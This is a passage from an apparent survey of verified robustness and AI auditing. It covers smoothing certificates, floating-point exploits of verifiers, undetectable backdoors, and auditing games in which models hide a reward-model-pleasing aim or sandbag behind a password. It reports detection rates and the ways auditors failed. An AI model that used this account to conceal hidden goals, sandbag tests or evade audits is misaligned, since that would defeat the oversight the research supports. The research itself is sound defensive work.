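Cohen and colleagues avoided analysing the network at all. Take any classifier *f*. To label a picture, make many copies, add random noise to each, run *f* on all of them and return the most common answer. This procedure is a new classifier, the smoothed version of *f*. The noise in each colour value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*. Let *p* be the probability that *f* gives the most common answer to a noisy copy, and suppose it is more than a half. Then no change to the picture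 smaller than

*R* = *σ*Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. Here Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point, measured in standard deviations from the mean, below which a fraction *p* of a normal distribution lies. If *σ* = 0.5 and *f* answers "panda" for 90% of noisy copies, then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and *R* is about 0.64.

The noisy copies form a cloud around the original picture, and when the attacker shifts the picture, the whole cloud shifts with it. We know only that *f* answers "panda" on 90% of the original cloud, so we have to consider the most vulnerable *f* that fits this description. Cohen and colleagues prove that this *f* separates "panda" from everything else by a flat boundary, at right angles to the attacker's shift. For 90% of the cloud to lie on the "panda" side, the boundary has to be 1.28 standard deviations from the centre, a distance of 0.64. A shift of exactly 0.64 puts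 the centre on the boundary and splits the cloud in half. After any smaller shift, most copies are still on the "panda" side. Every other *f* that fits does at least as well, so the guarantee holds for all of them. It can't be improved without more information, since the real *f* might be the worst one.

The theorem holds regardless of how *f* works, even if *f* has billions of weights and its developers are incompetent. Similarly, a proof checker makes it unnecessary to trust whoever wrote the proof.

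The defender can't calculate *p* exactly and has to estimate it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the most common answer and another 100,000 to find a value that *p* almost certainly exceeds. Each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so the confidence level is 99.9%. If all 100,000 copies get the same answer, the rule of three applies with 6.9 in place of 3, because the confidence level is higher. The chance of a different answer is then below 6.9/100,000, so *p* is at least 0.99993 and *R* is about 3.8*σ*. With *σ* = 0.5, that many copies can't certify any picture for more than about 1.9, however good the classifier is.

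With smoothing, the rule of three works even against an attacker, because the attacker chooses only the picture and the defender draws the noise. Smoothing makes robustness to an attacker a matter of probability, which can be estimated by sampling, but it also adds the random-number generator to the trusted computing base.

Certifying one ImageNet picture with this method took 110 seconds on a 2019 graphics card. Labelling a picture without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the classifier declined to answer 12% of the time. More noise allows larger certificates but obscures the picture. The smoothed classifier's accuracy on unaltered ImageNet pictures fell from 67% with *σ* = 0.25 to 44% with *σ* = 1.

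Researchers measure progress by certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that a classifier labels correctly with a certificate of at least a given size. Cohen and colleagues reached 49% on ImageNet at size 0.5. Later that year, *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) raised this to 56% by training the underlying classifier on adversarial examples.

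More recent systems use the kind of model that generates images to remove the noise before classifying the picture. The certificate is still valid, because the noise remover and the classifier together count as *f*. But the noise remover makes mistakes, so the classifier sees pictures unlike those it was trained on. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, searched for the noise that caused the most confusing mistakes and trained the classifier on the results. They report certified accuracy of 74% at size 0.5 and 64% at size 1.0, and claim the best results so far. They tested only 100 ImageNet pictures, though, so the 74% could be off by about nine points in either direction, which is more than their six-point lead over the previous method.

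*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) focuses instead on making certification faster. It uses a linear approximation to the network to calculate the effect of the noise, and reports certification nearly ten times as fast as standard smoothing, with higher certified accuracy.

### Networks built to be certified

Another approach gives certificates without any sampling. Suppose a network gives a picture a score and answers "panda" if the score is above zero. Suppose also that changing the picture changes the score by at most *K* times the size of the change, where *K* is called a Lipschitz constant. If the score is 2 and *K* is 4, any change smaller than 2/4 = 0.5 leaves the score above zero, so the network still answers "panda".

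Multiplying the constants of a network's layers gives a valid *K* for the whole network, but the result is usually too large to be useful. Ten layers that could each double a change give a *K* of 1,024, even if no actual change grows that much, and the certificate shrinks accordingly. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids this by building its network from operations that never increase distances, such as rotating a list of numbers, moving values to neighbouring positions in the picture, and dropping minus signs. Every layer then has a constant of 1, so the whole network does too.

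The restriction makes training difficult, and earlier networks of this type were small. Hu and colleagues found a way to keep the rotations exact enough during training with less computation, and scaled up to two billion weights. Their largest network has a certified accuracy of 41.2% on ImageNet at size 36/255, or about 0.14. A version trained for size 1.0 reaches 22.4%, while the best earlier network in their comparison reached 14.2%.

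| Work | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 | Kind of guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 49% | 37% | 99.9% confidence for each picture |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 74% | 64% | 99.9% confidence for each picture |
| Hu and colleagues, 2026 | not given | 22.4% | no sampling error |

Certificates therefore now exist for networks with billions of weights, but only for networks designed around the proof, so they don't show that exact verifiers can handle an ordinary network of that size. These networks also lose a lot of accuracy. The version trained for size 1.0 labels only 41% of pictures correctly even when nobody attacks it. A smoothed classifier is much more accurate, which in most uses seems worth a 0.1% chance of error for each certificate.

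### Changes larger than the certified size

These certificates are much weaker than the theorem about seL4, which covers every request that any program can make of the kernel. Each certificate covers only small changes to one picture, so every new picture needs its own certificate. A certified accuracy of 64% also means that for 36% of test pictures the classifier was wrong, gave no answer or had too small a certificate.

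The certified sizes are small too. An attacker who moves every colour value in a 224 by 224 picture up or down by one step out of 255 makes a change that nobody would notice. Its size is √150,528 / 255, or about 1.5, so a certificate for size 1.0 doesn't cover it. Shifting the photograph sideways by a pixel or two, or putting a sticker on the object before photographing it, can easily produce a larger change. These changes might not fool the network, but the proof doesn't guarantee that they won't.

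A certificate also applies to whatever picture the classifier receives, which an attacker may already have altered. If the alteration was larger than the certified size, the classifier could return a wrong answer with a valid certificate that small further changes will not affect it. A user who took the certificate to mean that the answer was right would be worse off than one without a certificate. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey, warns that people sometimes assume certified defences are safe from adaptive attacks, and cites the "Shadow Attack" that Ghiasi and colleagues designed to break them.

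The distance measure is part of the specification, and researchers chose it largely because it makes the mathematics tractable. They would like to rule out any change that fools the network but would not fool a person. However, nobody has a formula for which changes would fool a person.

### Rounding errors

Other attacks stay within the certified size and still change the network's answer. Most proofs about networks treat the weights and pixels as real numbers with unlimited precision, but computers store them in floating-point formats that keep a fixed number of digits. A common 32-bit format keeps about seven, so 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000. As a result, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 1.

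Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker can exploit floating-point error. For an already trained network and an exact verifier, they efficiently found inputs for which the verifier's claims of robustness were false. They also designed networks that made a conservative verifier give wrong results. As in the C fragment with wrapping arithmetic, the arithmetic assumed in the proof differed from the arithmetic the machine performed.

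Jia and Rinard's remedy is to make the verifier account for every rounding error, in its own calculations and in the network's. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, argue that current verifiers do only part of this. Some account for their own rounding errors, but their conclusions are about an ideal network with unlimited precision. The output of the network that users run depends on the hardware's precision and the order in which it adds numbers. That order can vary between machines and, on some machines, between runs.

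To test this, Szász and colleagues built networks that detect these features and change their behaviour in response. For example, a network could multiply a sum like the one above by a large weight. The sum would be 0 in the order that the verifier assumed but 1 on the user's machine, where it would change the network's answer. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. They also argue that verifying the deployed network properly would take much more computation.

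For an honestly trained network, rounding errors are usually tiny and matter only when a picture is very close to the limit of what the verifier can prove. A somewhat smaller certified size would often be enough to absorb them. This margin doesn't help if the adversary built the network, because they can make a rounding error matter as much as they like. Such a network contains a kind of backdoor triggered by the machine it runs on, so a user who receives a network and a proof from a stranger needs to know that the proof covers the arithmetic their own machine will perform.

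### Shortening a proof by understanding the network

Certificates treat a network as a black box or restrict its design. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) first worked out how a network does its job, then used that understanding to try to prove something about its behaviour as a whole. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse engineer a trained network's weights into an algorithm that people can understand.

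Gross and colleagues used a very small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. It receives a list of *K* numbers, each from 0 to 63, and has to output the largest. Most of the work concerned lists of four. Unlike recognising pandas, this task has an exact specification. They trained 151 of these networks from different random starting points, and the networks were right 99.92% of the time on average.

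The networks all use much the same method. A transformer has a mechanism called attention, which sets how much each item in the input contributes to the output. Here, each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by one. In the list 17, 5, 42, 40, the 42 gets about 12 times as much attention as the 40, and the others get almost none. A second part of the network copies the number that gets the most attention. The copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this rarely matters because all four numbers are that small in only about one list in 7,000.

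Each proof establishes a lower bound on the network's accuracy. It consists of a program that computes a number from the weights, together with a mathematical argument that, for any network of this design, the number cannot exceed the true accuracy. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program needs. The simplest program finds the exact accuracy by trying all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 lists and counting the right answers. Each extra item multiplies the number of lists by 64, so they could only do this for lists of up to four items.

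Understanding the network lets them check fewer lists. Because attention forms a weighted average, they could prove that if the network gets the right answer for every list with at most three different numbers, it gets the right answer for all lists. For example, it must be right on 17, 5, 42, 40 if it is right on every list that ends in 40, has 42 as its largest number and includes at most one of 17 and 5. The work therefore grows with the cube of the number of possible values, however long the lists are.

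Still shorter proofs treat parts of the network separately and assume the worst about each, which loses information. Suppose the network is right whenever the sum of two parts is positive, and both parts depend on the last number in the list. For one value of that number the parts are 5 and −3, and for another they are −3 and 5. The sum is 2 in both cases, so the network is always right. A proof that takes the worst value of each part separately gets −3 and −3, so it has to allow for a sum of −6. If the researchers know that the second part depends almost entirely on the last number, they can move most of it into the first part before looking for the worst case, and this tightens the bound. The average results over the 151 networks show that this makes a large difference in practice.

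| Proof | Operations, roughly | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Try every list | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Assume the worst about separate parts | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without the trick | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first and loses less than five percentage points. The next proof is 16 times shorter again but loses another 25 points. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies and found that the shorter proofs generally used more knowledge of how the network works. Among proofs of similar length, the bound tended to be better when the simplified description was closer to what the network did, although the relationship was loose.

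### Average accuracy and structureless errors

These bounds concern average accuracy over all possible lists, with every list equally likely. A guarantee of 95.3% allows for up to about 790,000 lists on which the network is wrong. The proof doesn't identify them, and an attacker needs only one. A compact proof is therefore a real proof, but not the worst-case guarantee that security requires. To exclude every failure, the bound would have to be above 99.99999%, but no valid bound can exceed the network's actual accuracy, which is 99.92%. The theorem's general form allows any formally defined score. Defining one is easy for the task of finding the largest of four numbers, but so far impossible for harmful behaviour.

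The greater obstacle to proofs about larger networks is what Gross and colleagues call structureless errors. The part of the network that determines where attention goes comes from multiplying several tables of numbers together. Each table is close to a much simpler one, and the small remainder looks like noise. These remainders mostly cancel when the tables are multiplied. A proof that doesn't multiply the tables out can't show this, so its error bound has to cover the case where the remainders reinforce each other. That bound is orders of magnitude larger than the true error, and the guaranteed accuracy falls to almost nothing.

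The same arithmetic applies to adversarial examples. The weights here are fixed, so nobody chooses the errors, but a proof that doesn't account for their pattern has to treat them as if an adversary had chosen them. The problem gets worse with every layer. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases there is no short explanation of why the noise cancels. If they are right, better interpretability would not help in those cases.

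Gross and colleagues' transformer had one layer and, from the dimensions they give, about 8,300 weights. Hu and colleagues' largest certified network has about 240,000 times as many. The transformer also lacked components that language models normally have, which Gross and colleagues leave to future work. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) says that Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025) continued the approach. It recommends compact proofs mainly as a way to grade explanations of a network. An explanation that leaves out something important will give a poor bound, however convincing it sounds.

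To get past the noise, Gross and colleagues suggest estimating how errors typically combine instead of assuming the worst. That might well work on much larger networks, but the estimate could be wrong, and an adversary who chose the weights could deliberately make it wrong.

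## Planted flaws in trained models and the auditors who look for them

A dishonest supplier that sells a model, or trains one for a customer, can choose its weights. Like the Multics system in which Karger and Schell planted a trapdoor, the model can then work normally until somebody supplies the trigger.

### A backdoor that testing cannot find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires a company to train a network to decide on loan applications. The bank can check the network's accuracy on applications with known outcomes. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it find, for any application, a tiny change that makes the network approve the loan, perhaps to the last digits of the amount requested. The company could sell this service to applicants.

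"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that any classifier can be given a backdoor that is activated with a secret key. Suppose a tester without the key can submit inputs to both the original classifier and the backdoored one and compare the answers. If standard digital signatures are secure, an efficient tester has only a negligible chance of finding even one input on which the two differ. "Efficient" means that the tester's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, which is how cryptographers usually model a realistic opponent. Even after seeing some backdoored inputs, such a tester can't use them to make new ones.

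Random tests fail here for the same reason that they would have missed the 72-bit Multics key. The theorem also covers every other efficient search, including adaptive searches that use each result to choose the next input. Any efficient method of finding an input on which the clean and altered models differ could also be used to forge signatures, which cryptographers have tried and failed to do for decades. Doubling a bank's testing budget would therefore be unlikely to help it find such an input. The bank is also worse off than the tester in the theorem because it has no clean original for comparison.

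This result assumes that the tester sees only the model's answers. A second result covers testers who can read every weight and all the training data, but it applies only to two fairly simple training methods, random Fourier features and a method for random networks with a single hidden layer. Both methods start by drawing random numbers. The supplier tampers only with those numbers and otherwise follows the method, and telling the resulting network from a clean one would require solving problems that cryptographers believe are intractable. The proof doesn't cover the deep networks behind today's language models, and the paper leaves open whether other popular training methods allow the same thing.

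The second result limits what robustness certificates can do. Suppose a training method produced networks with no adversarial examples, and a supplier planted an undetectable backdoor in one of them. Every input to that network would then have an adversarial example, but no efficient procedure could tell the network from a robust one. An efficient verifier that never wrongly certified a network would therefore have to refuse to certify the robust networks too.

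Goldwasser and colleagues consider several defences, each with a limitation. The bank could train the network a little further on its own data, but the signature-based backdoors can survive this. It could demand proof that the supplier ran an agreed training method using random numbers the bank provided. That might work if the supplier contributes only computing power, but usually the bank is also paying for the supplier's knowledge of how to train. Randomised smoothing helps if the bank knows how large the backdoor's changes to inputs are, but a supplier who knows how much noise the bank will add can plant a backdoor that uses larger changes.

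Neither theorem applies to flaws that arise by accident. These backdoors are hard to find because someone used a secret key to hide them, and there is no obvious reason why ordinary training would hide flaws that way. Accidental flaws may still be very hard to find, but how hard is an empirical question, and extra testing tends to find more of them.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

The bank may be able to remove the backdoor without finding it. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare their approach to washing one's hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none.

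Their example is a faulty program that adds numbers from 0 to 99, wrapping round to 0 after 99, and gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add 12 and 30, the user picks a random number, say 57, and asks for 12 + 57, which is 69. The user then asks for 30 − 57, which wraps round to 73, and for 69 + 73, which wraps round to 42. All three answers are right about 0.85³ = 61% of the time. If the user repeats this with fresh random numbers and takes the most common result, the chance of an error soon becomes tiny, although the user never learns which inputs are faulty.

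This version works only against random faults. The last question is always a pair of numbers that adds up to 42, so a malicious programmer could defeat the check by corrupting the 1% of pairs with that total. The paper's theorems cover malicious suppliers because each question, taken alone, looks like an ordinary random input. An accurate model is nearly always right on such inputs, even if the attacker chose the input that the user wanted answered. Smoothing doesn't give this protection because it queries the model only on inputs near the original, and the supplier could have corrupted all of them.

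In return, the user has to assume that the true answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or another function with a simple structure, such as a shallow decision tree. That may be reasonable for some kinds of financial prediction, but it is hard to see how it could hold for recognising pandas, let alone for conversation. The method also guarantees only that the cleaned answers are accurate on average and essentially the same whether or not there was a backdoor.

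### Catching the trigger when it arrives

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, use a game to study whether a defender can recognise a backdoor's trigger when someone uses it. An attacker chooses a function and a distribution of inputs. A trigger is then drawn at random from that distribution, and the attacker writes a backdoored function that gives a different answer on the trigger but differs from the original on at most a fraction *ε* of inputs. The defender receives either the original function with an ordinary input or the backdoored function with its trigger, and has to say which.

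Defence is possible only because the trigger is drawn at random. An attacker who knew the trigger from the start could choose an original function that already had an exception at that input, then "backdoor" it by moving the exception elsewhere. The defender could not tell the two functions apart. Real attackers often choose their own triggers, so assuming a random trigger substantially favours the defender.

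With unlimited computing time, the outcome depends on how flexible the attacker's functions are, as measured by their VC dimension *d*, the largest number of inputs on which functions of that kind can produce every possible combination of yes and no outputs. The best defender fails with a probability roughly proportional to *dε*, up to the failure rate of guessing. This defender learns the function from its outputs on random inputs, nearly all of which the attacker has left unchanged, and then predicts its output on the input in question. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and raises the alarm if most predictions disagree with the actual output.

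For a network with billions of weights, *d* is enormous, so this works only if the backdoor is extremely rare. A backdoor like the Multics one would be rare enough, but the defence could still take too long to compute. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defender can win whenever the functions are efficiently learnable. For decision trees with uniformly random inputs, defence takes no longer than computing a single answer. But under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defender can win against programs in general, because an attacker can scramble a program so thoroughly that reading it doesn't help. Trained neural networks presumably lie between decision trees and deliberately scrambled programs, but the theorems don't establish where.

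### Auditing games

A real supplier may not use cryptography to hide a flaw, and auditors can test how well they do against weaker concealment. In an auditing game, one group trains a flaw into a model and another group looks for it without knowing what it is. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such a game for Anthropic in 2025. They trained a model to please the reward model, the automatic grader that scores a model's answers during training, and to conceal this aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams discovered the aim.

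Interpretability contributed to this success. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that teams identified the aim by inspecting features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into parts people can often interpret. The autoencoder was one of several techniques in the game, so the result doesn't show how the teams would have done without it.

The UK's AI Security Institute ran a harder game, which Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) describe in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. A model sandbags when it hides what it can do, for instance by deliberately failing a test of dangerous capabilities. A red team of three or four people prepared five language models. Two underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team gave them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to arouse suspicion.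 A blue team of similar size had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, trying prompts and using probes, which are simple detectors trained on a network's internal activity. It caught one sandbagger, missed the other and wrongly flagged the three other models.

The blue team then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models further. It classified two of the five correctly, fewer than the 2.5 expected from random guessing. The probes correctly flagged one sandbagger on many tests, but the double negatives also triggered them.

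One technique removed sandbagging but didn't reliably detect it. After training on a single correct answer from a test, every sandbagging model performed at full strength. Some models that weren't sandbagging also improved, so improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. A tester who only wants to know how capable a model is can measure it after the extra training, without settling that question. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be unusually easy to unlock. They also say that ten models, five of them from an easier trial game, and a single blue team are too few to estimate a detection rate.

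### Detection rates by method

AuditBench replaces the human auditors with an AI agent so that researchers can repeat the audit many times. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 14 hidden behaviours into versions of a 70-billion-parameter language model. One version subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. They implanted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with invented documents describing the behaviour, and then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which produced 56 models in total. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools.

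All the agents could chat with the target model. The best additional tools used a second AI model to write many varied prompts. Some prompts had the target continue plain text outside the chat format, some had it write the user's next message, and some supplied the opening words of its answer.

| Tools in addition to chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with varied prompts | 58.0% |
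| Writing the user's messages, with varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Supplying the opening words, with varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Summaries from an automated auditor, Petri | 30.9% |
| Altering internal activity to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

These rates are generous because the agent could make ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. They also depend heavily on how the researchers trained the models. Averaged over all the tools, the agent found the behaviour in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest group, no tool beat plain chat by more than about two percentage points.

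Interpretability tools helped a little on the easiest group of models and did slightly more harm than good on those trained more strongly not to confess. In one case, a sparse autoencoder raised the agent's successes from 1 to 8 out of 16 runs, but two of the prompting tools reached 15. Sometimes the agent had the right evidence but didn't know how to use it. It also wasted time on false leads because the honesty tool made models confess to misdeeds they hadn't committed.

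A poor result may reflect one version of a tool rather than the whole approach. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that a better honesty tool found the behaviour in 83 to 91% of cases on the document-trained models, up from 35 to 39% with the original tool. But the best prompting tool had already reached 83 to 87% on the same kind of model without access to its internals.

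Anthropic also uses automated auditors on its own models. Its *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent holding hundreds of conversations in parallel found 7 of 10 implanted behaviours. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, by Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), a person and an auditing agent correctly sorted three models trained to sabotage Anthropic from two harmless ones. This was a much easier test than the sandbagging game because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide.

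### From planted flaws to natural ones

If auditors find 7 of 10 planted flaws, we can infer that they would find about 70% of natural ones only if both kinds are equally hard to find. There are reasons to think natural flaws could be easier or harder to find than planted ones.

Researchers usually plant a flaw by training a finished model on a narrow set of examples. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that this left obvious marks in 33 models. An AI agent could work out what the training had been about by comparing a model's internal activity before and after it, even on unrelated text. Ordinary training mixes many aims and would leave much weaker marks, so tests on planted flaws probably overstate how well tools that read internal activity work. *The Model Organism Lottery* also finds that interpretability results depend strongly on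 how researchers trained the test models. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes checking that the internal activity of a model with a planted flaw looks natural before using the model as a test.

On the other hand, Taylor and colleagues point out that a red team trains its models directly to fool auditors, which may make these models harder to catch than ones that go wrong by accident. For example, a model that started sandbagging without being trained to might reveal it in its written reasoning.

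Auditors can also try their tools on ordinary models. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes an automated auditor that elicited deception and attempts to escape oversight when run on 14 leading models. But nobody has a complete list of the flaws in those models, so we don't know what fraction the auditor found.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) tests one method on both planted and natural flaws. The method trains a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour, but lets only a small random share of its adjustable weights change, typically 3 to 25%. A model that already has the behaviour hidden in it should learn it more readily. The method distinguished the models in five pairs that differed only in a planted behaviour, which ten kinds of prompting attack failed to do.

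For the natural case, Kane and colleagues used a Qwen model that sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. An earlier large search had found prompts that caused this, but none that made the model lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. When only 5% of its weights could change, the model learned to fake running code to 64% of the level it reached when all of them could, and it didn't learn the other two behaviours at all. This is encouraging, but safety training may have pushed much harder against anger and drugs than against false claims about code, which would also make those two behaviours slower to learn. The auditor also has to suspect a behaviour before testing for it, and the researchers haven't yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

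### Estimating what is too rare to sample

Auditors are unlikely to see a failure that occurs once in a billion inputs, but a widely used model may well produce it. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) try to estimate such probabilities using the model's internals. They work at the Alignment Research Center, the group behind Christiano and colleagues' backdoor game.

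The researchers used small transformers with one, two or four layers and eight kinds of random text. The rare event was the model predicting one particular next token (a word or piece of a word). They estimated the true probabilities from about 4.3 billion samples for each combination of model and text type, and picked tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The estimates at the bottom of that range are rough because they rest on about four occurrences. Each method was then allowed 65,536 runs of the model. With that many runs, plain sampling would usually produce no occurrences of the token, and by the rule of three could show only that its probability was below about one in 22,000.

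One approach, importance sampling, draws more often from inputs that seem likely to produce the token, then corrects for the bias. If it makes an input a thousand times more likely to be drawn, it counts each success on that input as a thousandth of a success. This is red-teaming with a correction, and it works only if the search finds some inputs that produce the token.

The other approach doesn't need an input that produces the token. It records the network's activity just before the output for many inputs and splits each record into two parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, so that 65,536 records yield about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counts how many of these would produce the token. Wu and Hilton explain the appeal with a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function whose output looks random. The probability of a chosen 256-bit output can be estimated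 as one in 2²⁵⁶, even though nobody can find an input that produces it.

In their tests, both approaches beat plain sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate of the two. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) explains how each goes wrong. Importance sampling often gives an estimate of zero for the rarest tokens because its search finds nothing. Recombination treats the two parts as independent when they are only uncorrelated, so it can count combinations that the network never produces, and it tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, a one-in-a-billion event might become nine successive steps, each with a one-in-ten chance. This method often did better when overestimates and underestimates counted equally, but recombination could do better when underestimates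 counted as much worse, which is probably how a safety auditor would see them.

Similar methods have begun to work on harmful outputs, though at less extreme probabilities. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) cites earlier work that needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than usual for harmful outputs with a probability of about one in 10,000.

The Alignment Research Center has since worked without samples in a simpler setting, plain layered networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) describe the inputs by their averages, correlations and some finer statistics, and calculate how each layer changes these. They prove that, for networks with a large enough number *n* of units per layer, a version of this method reaches a given small error about *n* times faster than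 sampling. With 256 units per layer and four hidden layers, it beat sampling by a factor of more than 100 in some cases, and its advantage grew as events became rarer.

The proof bounds the average error over randomly chosen weights, not the error for any particular network, and training doesn't choose weights at random. Compact proofs had to allow for small errors in a network all adding up, which ruined their bounds. These estimates assume that the errors behave typically, which makes them much sharper, but an adversary could arrange the weights to violate that assumption. The estimates also can't expose the 2022 backdoors that withstand inspection of the weights. An efficient estimator that reliably gave different numbers for the clean and backdoored networks would tell them apart, and the theorem rules that out.

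Even a very accurate estimate could fail to rule out a trigger. Wu and Hilton suggest checking for models that behave well only during testing by using a distribution broad enough to include any input the model might encounter. Their transformers have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, so if all tokens are equally likely, a given five-token sequence has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁴. To rule out a single trigger of that length, an auditor would need a proven upper bound below that probability. The estimation methods have been tested only down to 10⁻⁹ and don't give upper bounds.

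## Whether AI assurance needs worst-case guarantees

Auditors who can estimate the odds of a rare failure, but can't rule it out, have to decide whether an estimate is good enough. Some researchers think powerful AI will be safe only with a guarantee that covers every case. Others doubt that anyone can state such a guarantee, let alone prove it, and would rely on testing, monitoring and limits on what a model may do. People on both sides support the more modest goal of formally verifying the software that confines the model.

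### Proof against a cleverer opponent

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make the boldest case for proof. They are concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people at most intellectual work. A malicious AGI would search for weaknesses better than any human hacker, so they expect it to find a way into any system that nobody has proved safe. But even an AGI can't prove a false theorem, and checking a proof takes little computation.

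Tegmark and Omohundro's plan builds on proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis. A program comes with a proof that it meets the recipient's specification, and the recipient's computer checks the proof before running the program. Tegmark and Omohundro want to apply the same rule to physical machines. They imagine terrorists who use AI to design a virus, have a laboratory make its DNA and spread it by drone. Under their plan, the design software, the DNA synthesiser and the drone would not operate without a proof of safety, and chips would not run programs that lacked one. People would keep control of the specifications. Most deployed programs would be ordinary code that AI had written and proved correct, because the insides of neural networks seem too messy to verify.

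Tegmark and Omohundro set aside requirements such as "don't drive humanity extinct" and suggest starting with easier ones, for example that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. A system can meet even this requirement and still let an attacker read its files, because someone who learns a key through a timing side channel has valid credentials. The physical machine may also not match the formal model, as Spectre and row-hammer showed.

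### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) asks for less than Tegmark and Omohundro do, although both are among its 17 authors. The paper would accept either a proof that a system never breaks its specification or an upper limit on the probability that it does. Either guarantee needs three components. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier establishes how well the system meets the specification, assuming that the world model is right.

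Suppose a neural network steers a warehouse robot at up to 2 metres per second. The specification is that the robot never touches a person while the robot is moving. In the world model, braking slows the robot by 2 metres per second every second, and people walk at up to 2 metres per second in any direction. The robot takes one second to stop from full speed and travels 1 metre in that time, while a person could walk 2 metres towards it. The verifier therefore allows full speed only while nobody is within 3 metres, and otherwise slows the robot down.

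The verifier checks whatever the network proposes, so it doesn't need to analyse the network itself. The world model allows for every path a person could take within the speed limit, rather than predicting one, an approach that Dalrymple and colleagues recommend for modelling human behaviour. But even with a sound proof, the moving robot could collide with someone who breaks that limit by running at 5 metres per second, with someone the camera had missed, or with anyone nearby if the floor was too wet for the brakes.

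Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each component. Their scale for verifiers runs from 0 to 10, with improvised tests at level 1 and a form of automated red-teaming at level 4. They think strong guarantees need at least level 8, at which testers can calculate how much they have not yet covered. Level 9 requires a sound upper limit on the probability of failure, and level 10 also requires a proof that people can read and check themselves. Their formal definition is looser, since it also admits estimates that are certain to become accurate only with unlimited computing time, and such estimates give no worst-case guarantee when somebody relies on them.

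Dalrymple and colleagues give several reasons why testing alone falls short. OpenAI and others evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. If a self-driving car covered a million miles without needing its test driver, Dalrymple and colleagues would conclude that it probably fails less than once in a million miles. (At 95% confidence, the rule of three only supports an upper limit of three failures per million miles.) They point out that even their conclusion could stop being true if other drivers became more aggressive around such cars.

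Redundant safeguards have a similar problem. If two detectors each miss one harmful input in 1,000, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one in a million. But an attacker will look for an input that fools both, and adversarial examples that fool one network can also fool another.

### Objections to the world model

Critics accept the logic of proof but doubt that anyone can meet its requirements. A proof that an AI system is safe would need a formal definition of harm, and nobody has one. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that a proxy for harm may work well in normal situations but fail once a capable AI system optimises for it, so a specification may have to be highly accurate.

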